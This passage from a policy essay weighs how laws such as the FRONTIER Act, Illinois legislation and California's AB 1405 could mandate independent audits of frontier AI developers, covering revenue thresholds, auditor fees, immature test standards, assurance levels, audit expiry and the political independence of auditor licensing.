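Illinois and the FRONTIER Act cover only companies with substantial revenue, which mostly avoids the common objection that small companies, unlike large ones, can't absorb the cost of a mandate. But these thresholds also exempt a well-funded laboratory with no product, even though it could train a very powerful model. A threshold based on spending alone would close this gap without burdening small companies.

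The objection is stronger for auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported a state estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5–10 million a year. AB 1405 lets the state recover its costs through registration fees. If 20 auditors had to cover the lower estimate, each would pay $250,000 a year, which a global accounting firm could afford but a nonprofit with ten staff could not. The final version of the bill also lets licensed accountants meet several of its requirements by following their profession's existing rules. California could avoid pushing out specialist evaluators by basing fees on income or by charging the companies that buy audits.

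Business groups also argue that the tests aren't ready. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. Kalkar and colleagues support compulsory evaluation but agree that many methods are immature. If a law names a particular test, companies will train their models to pass it, and lawmakers may take years to replace the test.

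Illinois avoids that danger by not naming any tests, but this lets companies set much of their own standard. A better approach would require auditors to state how much confidence their methods can support, so that the public doesn't mistake a limited check for a guarantee. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, described there as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which isn't feasible yet, they could rule out significant deception by the company. A law could require the lowest level now and raise the requirement as methods improve.

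Audits also go out of date. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so an annual audit would cover about six releases. A yearly check makes sense for slow-changing matters such as who can stop a release. Test results for a particular model should expire when the developer changes it significantly.

Developers may also shape the mandate itself. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as an attack that could kill 50 people. They argue that a system built around such risks would neglect more common harms, such as those from using AI to screen job applicants. Laws on frontier AI can reasonably start with the most serious dangers, because other laws already cover discrimination in hiring. But the draft bill's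 threshold is so high that it would prevent officials from acting on most of the faults that audits are likely to find.

The political objection is the hardest to answer. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have had CAISI license the auditors. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". That spring, the White House had removed CAISI's director after four days and told the centre to stop publishing assessments. An administration with the same control over licences could threaten an auditor that embarrassed a favoured company, or encourage harsh audits of a company it disliked.

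Lawmakers could have an independent nonprofit license auditors. Its leaders would serve fixed terms, it would publish reasons for its decisions, and those decisions could be appealed in court. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar body that would not conduct evaluations itself. Their plan would also place the fund's administrator under that body, though with separate governance. An auditor that displeased the body might then lose both its licence and its income, so a fully separate fund would be safer.

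In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The plan failed only because it broke the Senate's budget rules. For two decades a compulsory fee had meant that the inspectors didn't have to depend on the companies' goodwill, but Congress could still have ended the arrangement by passing a single law.
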